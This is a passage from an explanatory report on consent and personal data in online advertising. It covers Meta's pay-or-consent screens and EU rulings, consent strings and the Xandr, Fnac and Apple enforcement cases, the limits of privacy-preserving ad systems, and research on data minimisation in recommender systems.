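These figures come from different people answering different questions, so the gaps between them do not measure the effect of design alone. Even so, a company cannot prove that its users agree with tracking by citing its consent rate, because the rate depends heavily on how the company asked.

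noyb campaigns against consent or pay, but independent research points the same way. Timo Müller-Tribbensee, Klaus Miller and Bernd Skiera found in *Paying for Privacy* (2024) that most visitors to sites with such a wall consent and only a few pay. Publishers' traffic did not fall when they introduced it. The fee was higher than the advertising revenue a publisher earned from a visitor who consented.

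A defender of the model can argue that people saw the price and decided privacy was not worth it, as they might with a newspaper. This would be more convincing if the fee only replaced lost revenue. The fees also add up, so someone who regularly reads 20 sites that each charge €3 a month would pay €720 a year to avoid tracking. And because the paid version often removes adverts too, or includes extra articles, neither the few who pay nor the many who don't are clearly expressing a view about tracking.

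The European Data Protection Board adopted Opinion 08/2024 in April 2024 at the request of the Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg authorities. The opinion covers only large online platforms. The Board concluded that in most cases these platforms cannot obtain valid consent if users' only choices are to accept behavioural advertising or pay. It wants platforms to consider also offering a free version with adverts chosen using little or no personal data, such as contextual adverts.

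The opinion sets out four factors for regulators to consider when judging whether a choice is free. The first is *detriment*, meaning whether people would suffer by refusing, for example by losing contact with friends or work on a network they rely on. The second is an *imbalance of power*, which is more likely if the platform dominates its market. The third is *conditionality*, meaning whether the platform demands consent to something the service does not need. The fourth is *granularity*, meaning whether users can accept one purpose without the rest. A fee is not automatically unlawful, but it must not be so high that people have no real choice. The Board adds that companies should not treat data protection as a feature people have to pay for.

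The EU's General Court dismissed Meta's challenge to this opinion in April 2025 because such opinions do not directly bind companies. The court did not decide whether the Board was right.

### Meta's screens, from 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users in Europe a choice between free use with personalised adverts and a version without adverts for €9.99 a month on the web or €12.99 in the phone apps. Meta relied on the Court of Justice's mention of an "appropriate fee" in C-252/21.

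The screen also had to satisfy the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that places extra duties on a few very large companies, called *gatekeepers*. Article 5(2) requires a gatekeeper to ask for consent before it combines personal data from different services. People who refuse must get a less personalised but equivalent alternative. These duties applied to Meta from March 2024, and by July the European Commission had taken the preliminary view that the two-option screen broke them.

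Chan (2024) reported in *Worried about creepy ads on Instagram and Facebook?* that Meta added a third option in November 2024 and cut the price of the subscription. People who chose the free service could now select "less personalised ads". According to Wolters Kluwer's *Meta’s Second DMA Compliance Workshop*, these adverts use the person's age, gender and general location, and what they do during the current session. Meta estimated that this was 12% of the data behind its ordinary adverts. In exchange, users saw an occasional *ad break*, an advert that interrupts the feed.

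Few people may have found the new option. According to BEUC, users saw a screen saying they were "all set" after they chose between paying and seeing adverts, but before they reached the choice about personalisation. BEUC thinks the vast majority probably stopped there.

In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million. The decision covers only March to November 2024, when users had two options (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025). According to a Commission summary, the main reasons were that Meta offered no equivalent, less personalised alternative, that there was an imbalance of power between Meta and its users, and that people who refused could be disadvantaged.

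Lamb (2025), a vice president at Meta, sets out the company's response in *Why the Commission’s Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA*. He says the Commission ignored C-252/21, even though that ruling dealt with Meta's own business. He adds that telecoms companies and newspapers are allowed to charge for services just as essential, and that Meta is now the only company in Europe not allowed to offer a choice between paying and seeing personalised adverts.

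In *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?*, the legal scholar Barczentewicz also opposes the decision but explains how it gets round the ruling. The Commission reads the DMA as requiring both consent that is valid under the GDPR and, separately, a "specific choice" of a less personalised version, which only the DMA requires. The law lets this version be of lower quality if that follows directly from using less data, but the Commission treats a fee as a condition of access. On its reading, a gatekeeper that offers a free service with combined data therefore cannot charge for the version without it. If the judges agree, a fee could be lawful for a newspaper under the GDPR and unlawful for Meta under the DMA. Lamb's complaint of unequal treatment would then be an objection to the law itself, which was written to treat gatekeepers differently.

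Meta reworded and shortened its sequence of screens in June 2025 and changed it again in January 2026. In the current version, described in Meta's public compliance summary (Meta, 2026), the first screen still asks people to subscribe or to use the service "free of charge with ads". The subscription costs €5.99 a month on the web and €7.99 in the apps, with a smaller fee for each additional account. People who choose adverts and click "Agree" must then pick personalised or less personalised ones, and since March 2026 they have not been able to dismiss this question. Meta calls it a "dimmer switch" that every user can turn.

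BEUC acknowledges that Meta has removed the "all set" screen but says most of the problems remain. Someone can pay on the first screen without learning that a free version with less tracking exists. BEUC expects existing users to find personalised adverts already selected at the second question, because Meta carries over their earlier setting, which most of them never consciously chose. In the text, Meta warns of interruptions and less relevant adverts but does not mention the tracking that makes adverts personal. People who later change their minds will find the personalisation choice harder to locate than the payment choice.

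The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) was more favourable, calling the planned options an "effective choice". The Commission also promised to gather evidence on how many people took each option. In January 2026, Meta told investors that it had "aligned with" the Commission on the changes. That wording implies more agreement than the Commission had given. According to The Current, officials called the new option "a very good step forward" but said they would keep monitoring it.

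Preselection may be the easiest of BEUC's points to settle. Barczentewicz notes that it was the only feature of the 2024 version that the Commission questioned in its decision, and Meta could remove it without losing any revenue from people who truly prefer personalised adverts. The dispute over ad breaks is harder. Meta wants the breaks to make up for the lower revenue from less personalised adverts. BEUC replies that having less data does not require Meta to interrupt users. BEUC's reading seems closer to the law, because the reason for the breaks is revenue and Meta could show the same adverts in the ordinary feed. Barczentewicz thinks the Commission might still accept the breaks as a permitted loss of quality.

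Other campaigners object to the third option itself. Check My Ads' *Joint open letter to enforce the Digital Markets Act* (2026), signed with noyb and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, points out that less personalised adverts still draw on what a person views and which adverts they respond to. The signatories argue that this also needs consent, which makes Meta's offer "consent-consent-or-pay". They want the first screen to show three options side by side, one of which uses no personal data to choose adverts.

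Neither Meta nor the Commission appears to have published how many people chose each option. Those figures alone would not settle the argument, because a high share choosing personalised adverts could reflect either people's wishes or the preselected answer. Meta could test which by randomly varying the order, wording and starting position, as the banner researchers did. BEUC says Meta has not supplied proof that it tested the screens for neutrality.

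By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a decision on the new screens, and Meta's appeal against the fine appeared to be pending. MLex's *Meta contests EU fine for breaching DMA at court* (2025) lists Meta's arguments, including that the Commission misread the earlier ruling and disregarded the views of data protection authorities. Euronews (2026) reported a June 2026 judgment that upheld Meta's gatekeeper status for Messenger, but that was a different case.

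### One click, hundreds of companies

Meta asks its own users for consent and keeps a record of their answers. On a news site, the publisher asks for consent on behalf of every company in the real-time ad auction, and each user's answer has to be passed on with their data.

The industry's Transparency and Consent Framework does this with a *consent string*, a line of characters that the banner software writes after Anna clicks. It works like a row of switches. Some stand for purposes, such as building an advertising profile, and others for companies on a shared list. If the switches for profiling and for company 412 are both on, company 412 reads the string as permission to profile her. The string records only what the software registered, so company 412 cannot tell from it whether the banner was misleading, whether the refusal button worked, or whether a child was holding the phone.

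The Belgian data protection authority fined IAB Europe, which runs the framework, €250,000 in 2022. IAB Europe replied that it only wrote a standard and never handled anyone's data. In case C-604/22, decided in March 2024, the Court of Justice held that the string is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to a person, for instance through an internet address, even though IAB Europe needs help from others to make that link. The Court also held that IAB Europe may be a *joint controller*, an organisation that shares legal responsibility for data processing because it helps to decide why and how it is done. That responsibility covers recording people's preferences but does not automatically extend to the advertising that follows. A Brussels court applied the ruling in May 2025 and confirmed the fine, although it annulled the original decision on procedural grounds.

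A Norwegian case has since dealt with the companies that receive the data. Xandr, an advertising technology company now owned by Microsoft, ran software that apps, including the gay dating app Grindr, used to sell advertising space to advertisers. On 2 October 2026, the Norwegian authority fined Xandr 92 million kroner, about €8.5 million, for processing Grindr users' data without valid consent. The fact that someone uses Grindr is itself data about their sexual orientation, so Xandr needed explicit consent, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026).

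Xandr relied on Grindr to obtain users' consent. Grindr had made people accept its whole privacy policy to use the app, without asking separately about sharing data for advertising, and Norway's data protection authority had already fined it for this in 2021. Rijo (2026), in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*, reports Xandr's defence that it only followed Grindr's instructions. The authority answered that Xandr made its own decisions about the data and profited from them, and that no contract could transfer its legal duties. It also found that Xandr had deleted documents about the processing after learning it was under investigation. Xandr can still appeal.

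The authority's central rule is that each joint controller must check for itself that consent is valid and covers what that controller does with the data. A bidder with a fraction of a second to respond cannot check Anna's consent for each impression. It would have to inspect the consent screens of every app beforehand and refuse data from those that fail, which would be very expensive for a company that buys from thousands of apps. The conduct in this case ended in April 2020, so the decision does not show what Xandr does today. But it does make it harder for other companies in the chain to excuse themselves by saying that consent was someone else's responsibility. Finn Myrstad of the Norwegian Consumer Council, quoted in noyb's *Privacy win* (2026), says it is now "hard to see how today's surveillance-based advertising can be lawful at all".

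### When people refuse

A refusal also has to be passed along the chain. In March 2024, CNIL inspectors opened the shopping app of Fnac, a French retailer of books and electronics, and tapped "Continue without accepting". The app kept sending an identifier and details of the products they viewed to an outside domain, according to *CNIL fines Fnac €7m after its app tracked users who refused consent* (Rijo, 2026). Fnac had warned in its banner that some cookies, including ones for recommendations, would be set even after a refusal.

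Fnac did not dispute the tracking. It argued that it needed no consent, because European rules allow an app to store or read information on a phone without permission when this is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for. Fnac used the data to personalise the app and train its recommendation algorithm. The CNIL decided that suggesting products is commercial targeting and not part of the shopping service itself. In October 2026 it fined two Fnac companies €7 million in total and gave them a month to prove that they comply, with a penalty of €10,000 for each day after that.

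The decision matters for machine learning because it covers a retailer's suggestions inside its own app as well as adverts on other companies' sites. Fnac treated training its model as part of running the shop, and many companies could make the same argument. Such a breach is also hard for users to notice because the button appears to work.

The CNIL also fined the publisher of Vanity Fair's French website €750,000 in November 2025, according to its notice *Cookies placed without consent* (2025). Inspectors had clicked "refuse all" and still found cookies that required consent, according to PPC Land's *CNIL fines Vanity Fair publisher €750,000 for cookie violations*. The publisher had taken some of its explanations from the industry's framework, and the CNIL found them insufficient. CNIL's *Transfer of data to a social network for advertising purposes* describes a €3.5 million fine for another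 company, which passed data from its loyalty programme to a social network for targeted advertising.

### Agreeing to conclusions that nobody has drawn yet

Better consent screens and honest companies could correct most of these failures, but a deeper objection would remain. Informed consent requires Anna to foresee roughly what will follow, and no one can tell her what a model will infer.

Suppose a woman agrees in January that a platform may use the videos she watches to choose adverts. In June, the platform retrains its model on new data from millions of other people. The model detects a mix of cookery and late-night videos that is common among people who are about to separate, and it starts showing her adverts for small flats. Her own data are of the same kind as in January, but other people's behaviour has changed what the platform can infer from them. The platform could not have warned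 her in January because it did not know about the pattern, and it may not know in June either, since the model stores the pattern as unlabelled numbers.

Daniel Solove made a version of this argument in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013). He argued that people decide about one piece of data at a time, but the harm often comes from combining pieces years later, so even a well-informed person cannot weigh that harm when asked to consent. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum (2014) added a problem they called the "tyranny of the minority", in which the few people who reveal a trait let a model infer it about everyone who behaves similarly. Lookalike audiences are an example of this.

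Withdrawing consent also does less than people might expect. Anna can stop the platform from using her data in future, but this does not make the earlier use unlawful, and changing a setting does not remove the influence of her clicks on a model already trained on them.

The EDPB makes a similar point in Opinion 08/2024. In a passage BEUC quotes, it says that platforms must tell users about background processing, because otherwise users "may not be able to foresee" how their data will be used. The EDPB treats this as a problem that better information can solve, while Solove's argument implies that part of it would remain.

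### Three replies

Defenders of consent can reply that this standard is too strict. Patients agree to operations without knowing every possible result, and under the GDPR people consent to a purpose, not to each calculation. This is a good answer when the purpose is narrow, such as a 30-day reminder about shoes Anna looked at, but not when it is as broad as "personalised adverts". A surgeon also knows the main risks and must explain them. The objection is therefore stronger against consent to open-ended profiling than against consent to targeting in general. Companies could answer much of it by promising not to draw certain kinds of inference, if outsiders could check that they kept the promise.

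Others would change where people make the choice. If Anna set her preference once in her browser, she would not have to answer dozens of banners a week, and no website could hide the refusal button. The EU is debating such a rule. Evidence from Apple's prompt suggests that people refuse far more often when the operating system presents the choice than when a banner does, although the different wording may explain part of the gap. A single setting would remedy fatigue and manipulative design, but people still could not foresee what companies might infer about them.

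Another reply is to ask people what they find acceptable rather than infer it from their clicks. In a 2009 survey by Joseph Turow and colleagues, 66% of American adults did not want adverts tailored to their interests. When the researchers described common ways of gathering the data, the share who objected rose to between 73% and 86%, depending on the method. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper found that 58% of Americans both wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and had come to accept that they had little. They called this resignation, which could explain high consent rates without assuming that people approve.

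Surveys have the opposite weakness to banners, because people give up nothing by saying no to an interviewer. Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker (2017) found that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology offered a free pizza readily gave away their friends' email addresses, including students who had said they cared about privacy. Neither a survey nor a click reveals a settled preference. Surveys are more useful for setting the default. If most people object to a practice once someone explains it to them, a law can reasonably keep it switched off unless the company persuades people to turn it on.

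## Do private ad systems protect what people want protected?

If Anna's record stayed on her phone, and the phone released only encrypted reports and noisy totals, she would have much less to consent to. These designs protect her as an individual, but advertisers mostly want to learn about groups. Hogan and colleagues prove that any advertising system useful enough to pay for reveals something new about the people who see the adverts. This holds even with differential privacy, which adds noise so that the totals hardly depend on any one person.

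### What a noisy total gives away

In the meal-kit test, a company compares two adverts, only one of which shows a toddler. People respond more to adverts that resemble their own lives, so the company can learn from the result whether its audience contains many parents. It could learn the same thing by showing one advert to two audiences, "busy parents" and "busy people".

In a hypothetical version of the test, each advert reaches 10,000 people. The toddler advert persuades 3% of parents and 1% of everyone else to sign up, while the plain advert persuades 1% of parents and 2% of everyone else.

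| Parents in the audience | Sign-ups from the toddler advert | Sign-ups from the plain advert |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 140 | 180 |
| 70% | 240 | 130 |

With a privacy loss of ε = 0.5, the noise in each total is typically about 2.8 sign-ups, which is enough to hide whether Anna signed up but not the difference between 140 and 240 sign-ups. If the company knows the response rates from earlier campaigns, it can calculate the share of parents. Even if it doesn't, it can see which advert got more sign-ups, though it might misread the reason.

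Differential privacy deliberately allows this. It lets researchers publish the finding that smoking causes cancer, even though that finding reveals something about every smoker. Hogan and colleagues think such inferences are more invasive in advertising, where the audience can be a list of known people. In their example, statistics show an unusually high rate of cancer among the members of a science-fiction book club. The finding concerns the health of those particular members rather than science-fiction readers in general, and an advertiser who uploaded their names would know who they were.

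### The theorem and its bound

*Attribute privacy*, a definition by Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2022), protects facts about a group. Let g be the share of an audience that has a sensitive trait, and let R be the report the advertiser receives. In simplified form, the definition requires that for every possible report r and any two shares a and b:

Pr[R = r | g = a] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R = r | g = b]

A report must therefore be almost as likely to come from an audience full of parents as from one with none. In the invented test, the toddler advert would bring 100 sign-ups from an audience without parents and 300 from one made up entirely of parents. Hiding that gap of 200 with the same kind of noise at ε = 0.5 would typically put the total off by about 570, which is too large an error for any company to use the report to compare its adverts.

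Hogan and colleagues show that this conflict is general. Their model has four parts. Targeting picks an advert for each person, engagement determines whether the person responds, attribution gives an advert the credit, and reporting turns the credits into totals. Each part must meet a definition of usefulness. Suppose a person fits one advert's audience better than another's by Δ. Targeting is useful if the probability of showing the better-fitting advert is at least α × Δ higher than that of showing the other, so α measures how accurate the targeting is. Reporting is useful if the advertiser can still run a statistical test, such as comparing two adverts, with a limited increase in errors.

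The proof uses a guessing game. A coin toss decides which of two populations supplies the audience, for example one with 20% parents or one with 70%. The advertiser runs its campaign, reads the report and guesses which population it was. Suppose that without any privacy protection, a campaign of n people lets it guess correctly five times in six. Hogan and colleagues then add the protections one at a time:

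1. They make the targeting less accurate. The two populations still respond differently, though by less, so the advertiser needs a larger campaign. They calculate how much larger.
2. They add differential privacy to the report. A known result in statistics limits how many more people the advertiser needs to overcome the noise.

The advertiser now guesses correctly at least 23 times in 30, or about 77% of the time, with a campaign of size n′, where

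n′ < (100n ÷ ε) × (α ÷ α′)

Here α is the accuracy of targeting without privacy protection and α′ is the accuracy with it. If ε is 0.5 and the protection halves the accuracy, the bound is (100 ÷ 0.5) × 2 = 400 times the original size. An advertiser therefore needs at most 400,000 people in a private system to learn nearly everything it could learn from 1,000 in an ordinary one. If the report helps the advertiser guess the trait better than chance, the report depends on the trait, so the system has not kept it private.

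The figure of 400 is an upper limit, and real campaigns may need far fewer people. In simulations, the difference between private and ordinary systems shrank as campaigns grew. The researchers note that this favours big advertisers over small ones.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees a leak about some trait, but that trait could be a preference for spicy food rather than an illness. The proof also assumes that ε is below 1, that a single advert causes each sale, and that the advertiser could tell the populations apart without privacy protection. Its last step treats any dependence on the trait as a failure, although the definition allows a little. The general conclusion is less surprising than it sounds, because any report that helps an advertiser choose between adverts must reveal something about the people who responded. The bound is more useful, since it limits how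 much the noise can slow an advertiser down.

Hogan and colleagues acknowledge that contextual advertising can leak information in the same way, yet people strongly prefer it to behavioural advertising. The researchers therefore think designers should consider how sensitive each leak is as well as how large. Current reporting systems treat an advert for therapy exactly like one for clothes because their designers, following the principle of data minimisation, gave them no data on an advert's subject or target audience. The researchers would provide this data so that the systems could apply attribute privacy to sensitive traits and report the rest more freely. Such a system might also detect when an employer targets a job advert by sex.

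The system Hogan and colleagues propose would protect people better against the leaks they care about, but the reporting service would have to hold more data, and somebody would have to decide which adverts are sensitive. If the system classed a low-sugar recipe box as food, a company could learn about people's diabetes by testing adverts for it. Hogan and colleagues expect technical and legal obstacles, and they have not built the system.

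### Recognising people by their interests

Google's Topics had a more basic weakness, because it could help companies recognise individuals. Suppose a newspaper and a shop each receive Anna's topics every week and want to find the visitors they share. Over several weeks, both collect most of her regular interests. They can discard many of the random topics that Chrome mixes in, because those rarely appear twice. If hardly anyone else combines beekeeping, opera and motor racing, the companies can infer that the two lists belong to the same person.

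*On the Robustness of Topics API to a Re-Identification Attack* (Jha and Mellia, 2023) tested this attack with real traffic and models of larger populations. In a pool of 1,000 users, the chance of a correct match reached 15–17%. *A Public and Reproducible Assessment of the Topics API on Real Data* (Beugin, 2024) used the browsing histories of 1,207 real people and found much lower rates of 2% after one observation of their topics, 3% after two and 4% after three. Random guessing would succeed less than 0.1% of the time.

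The two studies used different data and methods, so the gap between their results doesn't show that Topics improved. Part of the gap is probably due to time, because Jha and Mellia's attacker keeps accumulating topics, and the risk in Beugin's test grew with each observation. Both pools were also small. Among the millions of visitors to a large website, more people would share Anna's interests, so the rate should be lower.

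Google's stated aim was to make it difficult to re-identify significant numbers of people, not to prevent all re-identification. By that standard, a 4% re-identification rate is defensible, since a third-party cookie can be used to recognise nearly every browser that accepts it. However, Google supported its own estimates with a private dataset, so outsiders could not reproduce them. Beugin also found that Topics does not protect everyone equally, so an average rate may understate the risk to someone with unusual interests.

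### Tracking after "Ask App Not to Track"

Apple makes a simpler promise with its permission prompt, and researchers can check it by watching what apps send. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) studied 1,759 iPhone apps and could analyse 1,685 of them, comparing versions from before and after the new rules. Apple stopped apps from reading the advertising identifier without permission. But the apps contained about as many tracking libraries on average as before, and many still collected details that can help to recognise a phone. Nine apps got around the rules altogether by sending such details to Umeng, a company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Umeng's servers returned an identifier that different apps could share.

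Nine apps are about 0.5% of the sample. The true share could be higher, because researchers who examine a phone's traffic cannot see whether companies match people on their own servers.

Reporters at The Washington Post ran a smaller test in 2021 with the privacy company Lockdown. They asked the game Subway Surfers not to track them, but it still sent an advertising company 29 pieces of information about the phone, including its internet address, free storage and exact battery level. Together, such details can single out a device. Apple told the newspaper that it was contacting the companies involved, but the reporters saw no change several weeks later.

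Both tests date from the first year of the rules, so they are poor evidence of how common the practice is in 2026.

### When the owner of the browser or phone sets the rules

Removing cookies or advertising identifiers hurts small publishers more than it hurts platforms with plenty of their own data, and it gives the browser or phone maker control over what its competitors can measure. Authorities have investigated both Google and Apple over these competition concerns.

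Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated Google's plan to block third-party cookies in Chrome. In February 2022, it accepted binding promises from Google without ruling on whether the plan was illegal. IAPP's *UK competition regulator, Google settle on Privacy Sandbox commitments* (2022) reports that Google agreed to limit data sharing within the company and to restrict cookies only with the CMA's approval. The CMA (2025) said in June that without this oversight, the original plan could have weakened competition. Weaker competition would have harmed consumers, who ultimately pay for advertising.

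The CMA's *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes* (2025) records that the CMA received 15 responses to its proposal to release Google from its commitments, decided that its concerns no longer arose, and ended the commitments in October 2025. Because Google had dropped its plan, the CMA never had to decide whether a completed Privacy Sandbox would have been fair to competitors. James Rosewell, whose group Movement for an Open Web had brought the complaint, called the release "a victory for the Open Web", according to MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments* (2025). The outcome favoured competing advertising companies but left Chrome's users with third-party cookies on by default.

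### The cases against Apple

After Apple carried out its plan, France's competition authority fined it €150 million in March 2025 for abusing its dominant position between April 2021 and July 2023. Autorité de la concurrence's *Targeted advertising* accepts the aim of the prompt but objects to how Apple applied it. Pressing "Allow" does not give valid consent under French data protection law, so publishers also have to show their own consent banner. A user who wants to allow tracking therefore has to agree twice, while one refusal is enough to block it. If half of users accepted each request, and the two choices were independent, a quarter would accept both.

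Apple was less strict with its own apps, where it did not ask for consent until iOS 15 and has since asked only once. The French authority found that small publishers suffered most, because they have little data of their own. The authority also consulted the CNIL, which said that minor changes would let one prompt meet both requirements and still protect users. This undermines the idea that Apple had to burden its competitors to protect privacy.

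Apple has appealed the French watchdog's decision on App Tracking Transparency (Comte and Hirst, *Apple appeals French watchdog’s app tracking transparency decision*, 2025). In January 2026, a Paris judge declined to suspend the tracking prompt (MacRumors, *Apple Can Still Offer a Key iPhone Privacy Feature in France*, 2026). The appeal court has not yet ruled on the merits (case tracker, *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*).

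Italy's authority reached a similar conclusion. It said Apple should have let developers obtain consent in a single step, with the same protection for users (AGCM, *The Italian Competition Authority fines Apple over 98 million euro*, 2025). It also said the design had made competitors' advertising more expensive (Ferrari and Hirst, *Apple fined €98m in Italy for abusive app-tracking rules*, 2025). Apple said it would appeal. Small publishers may be the main victims, but they are not the only companies that want the prompt changed. The case began with a complaint from Meta, according to the law firm Portolano Cavallo's *Italian Competition Authority fines Big Tech*.

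The German case ended in August 2026 without a fine or a finding that Apple had broken the law. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) sets out the Federal Cartel Office's preliminary view that Apple steered people towards refusing other companies' requests and accepting its own. The prompt for other companies showed a warning hand and used the word "tracking", while Apple's used "personalised advertising". Nick Heer, a blogger quoted in Tsai's *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (2026), points out that the option to refuse was at the top of the prompt for other companies and at the bottom of Apple's.

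Apple rejected this assessment but made binding commitments. It will remove the hand and the word "tracking", and make the wording and order of the options in the two prompts more similar. Publishers will have up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, instead of the current one or two sentences. They may also combine Apple's prompt with their own consent request, so that one answer counts for both. If they keep the two separate but linked, they cannot show Apple's prompt to people who have already refused in the publisher's banner.

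Apple has four months from formally receiving the decision to make the changes, so they were not yet due in early December 2026. An independent trustee will then monitor them for seven years. The commitments bind Apple only in Germany, but Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* reports that the changes will apply in almost all EU countries. Apple told Reuters that its current prompt is clear and effective and that the German data protection authorities agree. According to PPC Land, those authorities support the prompt but do not think data protection law requires it.

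Users may find the new version harder to deal with. In *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, Dachwitz (2026) expects longer and more complicated requests, and 4,000 characters give publishers plenty of room for persuasion. The Cartel Office's president, Andreas Mundt, says the aim is a free and informed decision, not more consent. PPC Land cites an industry average consent rate of 38% for the first quarter of 2026. A sharp rise after the redesign would suggest that the warning hand and the word "tracking" had caused many of the refusals, although the publishers' longer explanations could also contribute to the rise.

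Poland and Romania have been running their own investigations, and a former British competition official has filed a $2.7 billion class action in the UK, according to AppleInsider's *Apple sued over App Tracking Transparency in $2.7 billion class action* (2026). ZAW (2026), which represents the German advertising industry, sees the German decision as a basis for damages claims. Claimants in Germany would still have to prove an infringement, because the decision did not establish one.

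The French and German authorities both accept that Apple may protect privacy more strictly than the law requires. They object to Apple applying looser rules to its own advertising than to other companies' advertising. Apple could have answered that objection by using the stricter prompt for its own advertising too, which would have given users more protection.

### Collection, inference or use?

Private designs mainly limit how much data companies collect. Whether this satisfies people depends on what they object to. In the surveys that Hogan and colleagues review, people consistently reject targeting by health, political beliefs or sexuality. They accept targeting by age and gender, and their view of targeting by location and relationship status depends on the circumstances. Schoenebeck, Goray and colleagues (2023) found that people were far less comfortable with adverts for divorce lawyers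 than with adverts for dating services, although both can rely on the same fact about them. Here people object to how the data is used, so it would make little difference if Anna's own phone had worked out that her marriage was in trouble.

In other surveys, like the one by Turow and colleagues, respondents give more weight to how companies obtain and share the data. Wei, Stamos and colleagues (2020) used 231 Twitter users' own data to show them how advertisers had targeted them. The users considered uploaded customer lists, lookalike audiences and retargeting among the most invasive methods.

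In *Consumers' Perceived Privacy Violations in Online Advertising*, Jerath and Miller (2024) asked Americans about private advertising designs. People saw ordinary behavioural targeting as a serious violation of their privacy. Keeping the data on their own device reduced the perceived violation only slightly, and targeting groups instead of individuals made no significant difference. People saw contextual advertising without tracking as much less of a violation, and untargeted adverts without tracking as no more of a violation than no adverts at all.

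This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it is discouraging for engineers who hoped that moving the profile to the phone would resolve people's privacy objections. But the participants were judging descriptions of systems they had not used, and some may have doubted that the data would stay on the device. If so, independent checks could improve their opinion. People who object to any profile of their behaviour, wherever it is stored, would still prefer adverts based on the page they are viewing.

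## How much personal data does targeting need, and what is it worth?

If companies dropped the profile or kept a much shorter one, someone would lose money. The loss would depend on how much worse predictions get with less data, and on who earns the income from good predictions. The shoe retailer in the audit could decide what to keep by counting its buyers. A platform that feeds thousands of actions per person into a model needs a more general test, and researchers have begun to develop one using film and music recommendations.

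### Turning "necessary" into a number

Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) point out in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* that an aim such as "improving user experience" is generally too vague to count as a purpose under the GDPR. They propose tying the purpose to a measure of performance. The company would decide how much performance it can give up, then keep the least data per person that holds the loss within that limit.

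The margin can apply to the average user or to every user. Suppose a company allows its prediction error to rise by up to 0.05 stars and deletes most of the film ratings from three users. The error stays the same for Anna and Ben but rises by 0.12 for Clara. The average rise is 0.04, which is within the margin if it applies to the average user, but Clara's rise exceeds it if it applies to every user.

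Biega and colleagues tried this on about 2,500 users of MovieLens, a film-rating website, who had each rated at least 45 films. The recommender system learned from all the ratings of 70% of these users. The team then shortened the rating histories of the other 30% and had the system predict ratings it had not seen, using two common methods. *Nearest neighbours* finds the 30 people with the most similar ratings and averages their ratings of the film. *Matrix factorisation* describes each person and each film with 30 numbers and calculates how well they match. The table gives the typical error in stars, for ratings from half a star to five, when the team chose at random which ratings to keep.

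| Ratings kept per person | Share of data withheld | Error, nearest neighbours | Error, matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All available | – | 0.915 | 0.818 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.963 | 0.828 |
| 7 | 90% | 1.013 | 0.843 |
| 3 | 96% | 1.051 | 0.861 |
| 1 | 99% | 1.062 | 0.876 |

With matrix factorisation, withholding four-fifths of the data raised the error by only about 1%. Its ranking of films hardly changed even when it had only one rating per person. The researchers warn against reading too much into such small differences, because 61% of ratings were 3, 3.5 or 4 stars, so a system can do fairly well by guessing near the middle. A second dataset, of Google reviews of places, showed the same trends.

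Accuracy also depended on which ratings the system kept. With nearest neighbours, keeping a person's 15 most widely rated films gave an error of 0.935, against 0.974 for the 15 most recent. A time limit, which deletes the oldest records first, was therefore not the way to minimise data with the least loss of accuracy. But the test ratings came from the whole period, so recent ratings had no advantage, and they would be more useful to a shop predicting next week's sales. Keeping people's favourites left profiles that were easier to recognise than profiles of popular films, so two histories of the same length can carry different privacy risks.

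### A different amount for each person

Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, object to keeping the same number of records for everyone, because some people's tastes are harder to predict. They look for the smallest part of each person's history that preserves a set share of the original quality:

smallest I ⊆ H such that quality(I) ÷ quality(H) ≥ η

Here H is the full history, I is the part the system keeps, and η (eta) is the target. The team tested two recommendation models, EASE and ItemKNN, on films from Netflix and MovieLens and on songs from the Million Song Dataset. EASE is one of the most accurate models on these datasets, and ItemKNN is simpler and less accurate. The table gives the smallest share of people's histories that the team managed to keep.

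| Dataset | EASE, target 98% | EASE, target 100% | ItemKNN, target 98% | ItemKNN, target 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | 49% | 98.5% | 27% | 92.5% |
| MovieLens | 61% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 99.9% |
| Million Song | 67% | 97.8% | 49% | 88.2% |

Using EASE, Leysen and colleagues could discard half the Netflix data if they accepted a 2% loss of quality, but almost none if they accepted no loss. The 100% target was stricter than it sounds, because they estimated each person's tastes from the model's own output, so a shorter history had to produce nearly the same recommendations. Even so, they conclude that the choice of model, quality measure and target largely determines what counts as "necessary". Companies normally make those choices themselves, and Meta, whose revenue responds to even tiny gains in accuracy, could argue for a target very close to 100%.

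The method also takes a lot of computation. The program had to run EASE about 6,300 times to shorten one person's Netflix history to the 98% target. It also needed the full history to begin with, so a company could use it to decide what to delete but not what to avoid collecting. Both studies cut only the data used to make predictions about a person, after the models had learned from other people's full histories. They are good evidence that Anna could hand over much less data, provided that many others still hand over a lot.

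### Who gets worse predictions

Some individuals had substantial losses that were not visible in the average results. Biega and colleagues examined whether six characteristics, including the length of a person's history and the variety of films in it, explained the differences between people. With the nearest-neighbours method, these characteristics explained at most about a tenth of the variation, so a company could not easily predict whom it would affect. Losses varied most among people with few ratings or unusual tastes.

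People whose predictions had been most accurate with full data tended to lose the most accuracy when the system used less. Their low initial error means the system had served them well, although Biega and colleagues describe them as "underserved". Part of the pattern is probably statistical, since predictions that were accurate partly by luck are likely to get worse after any change.

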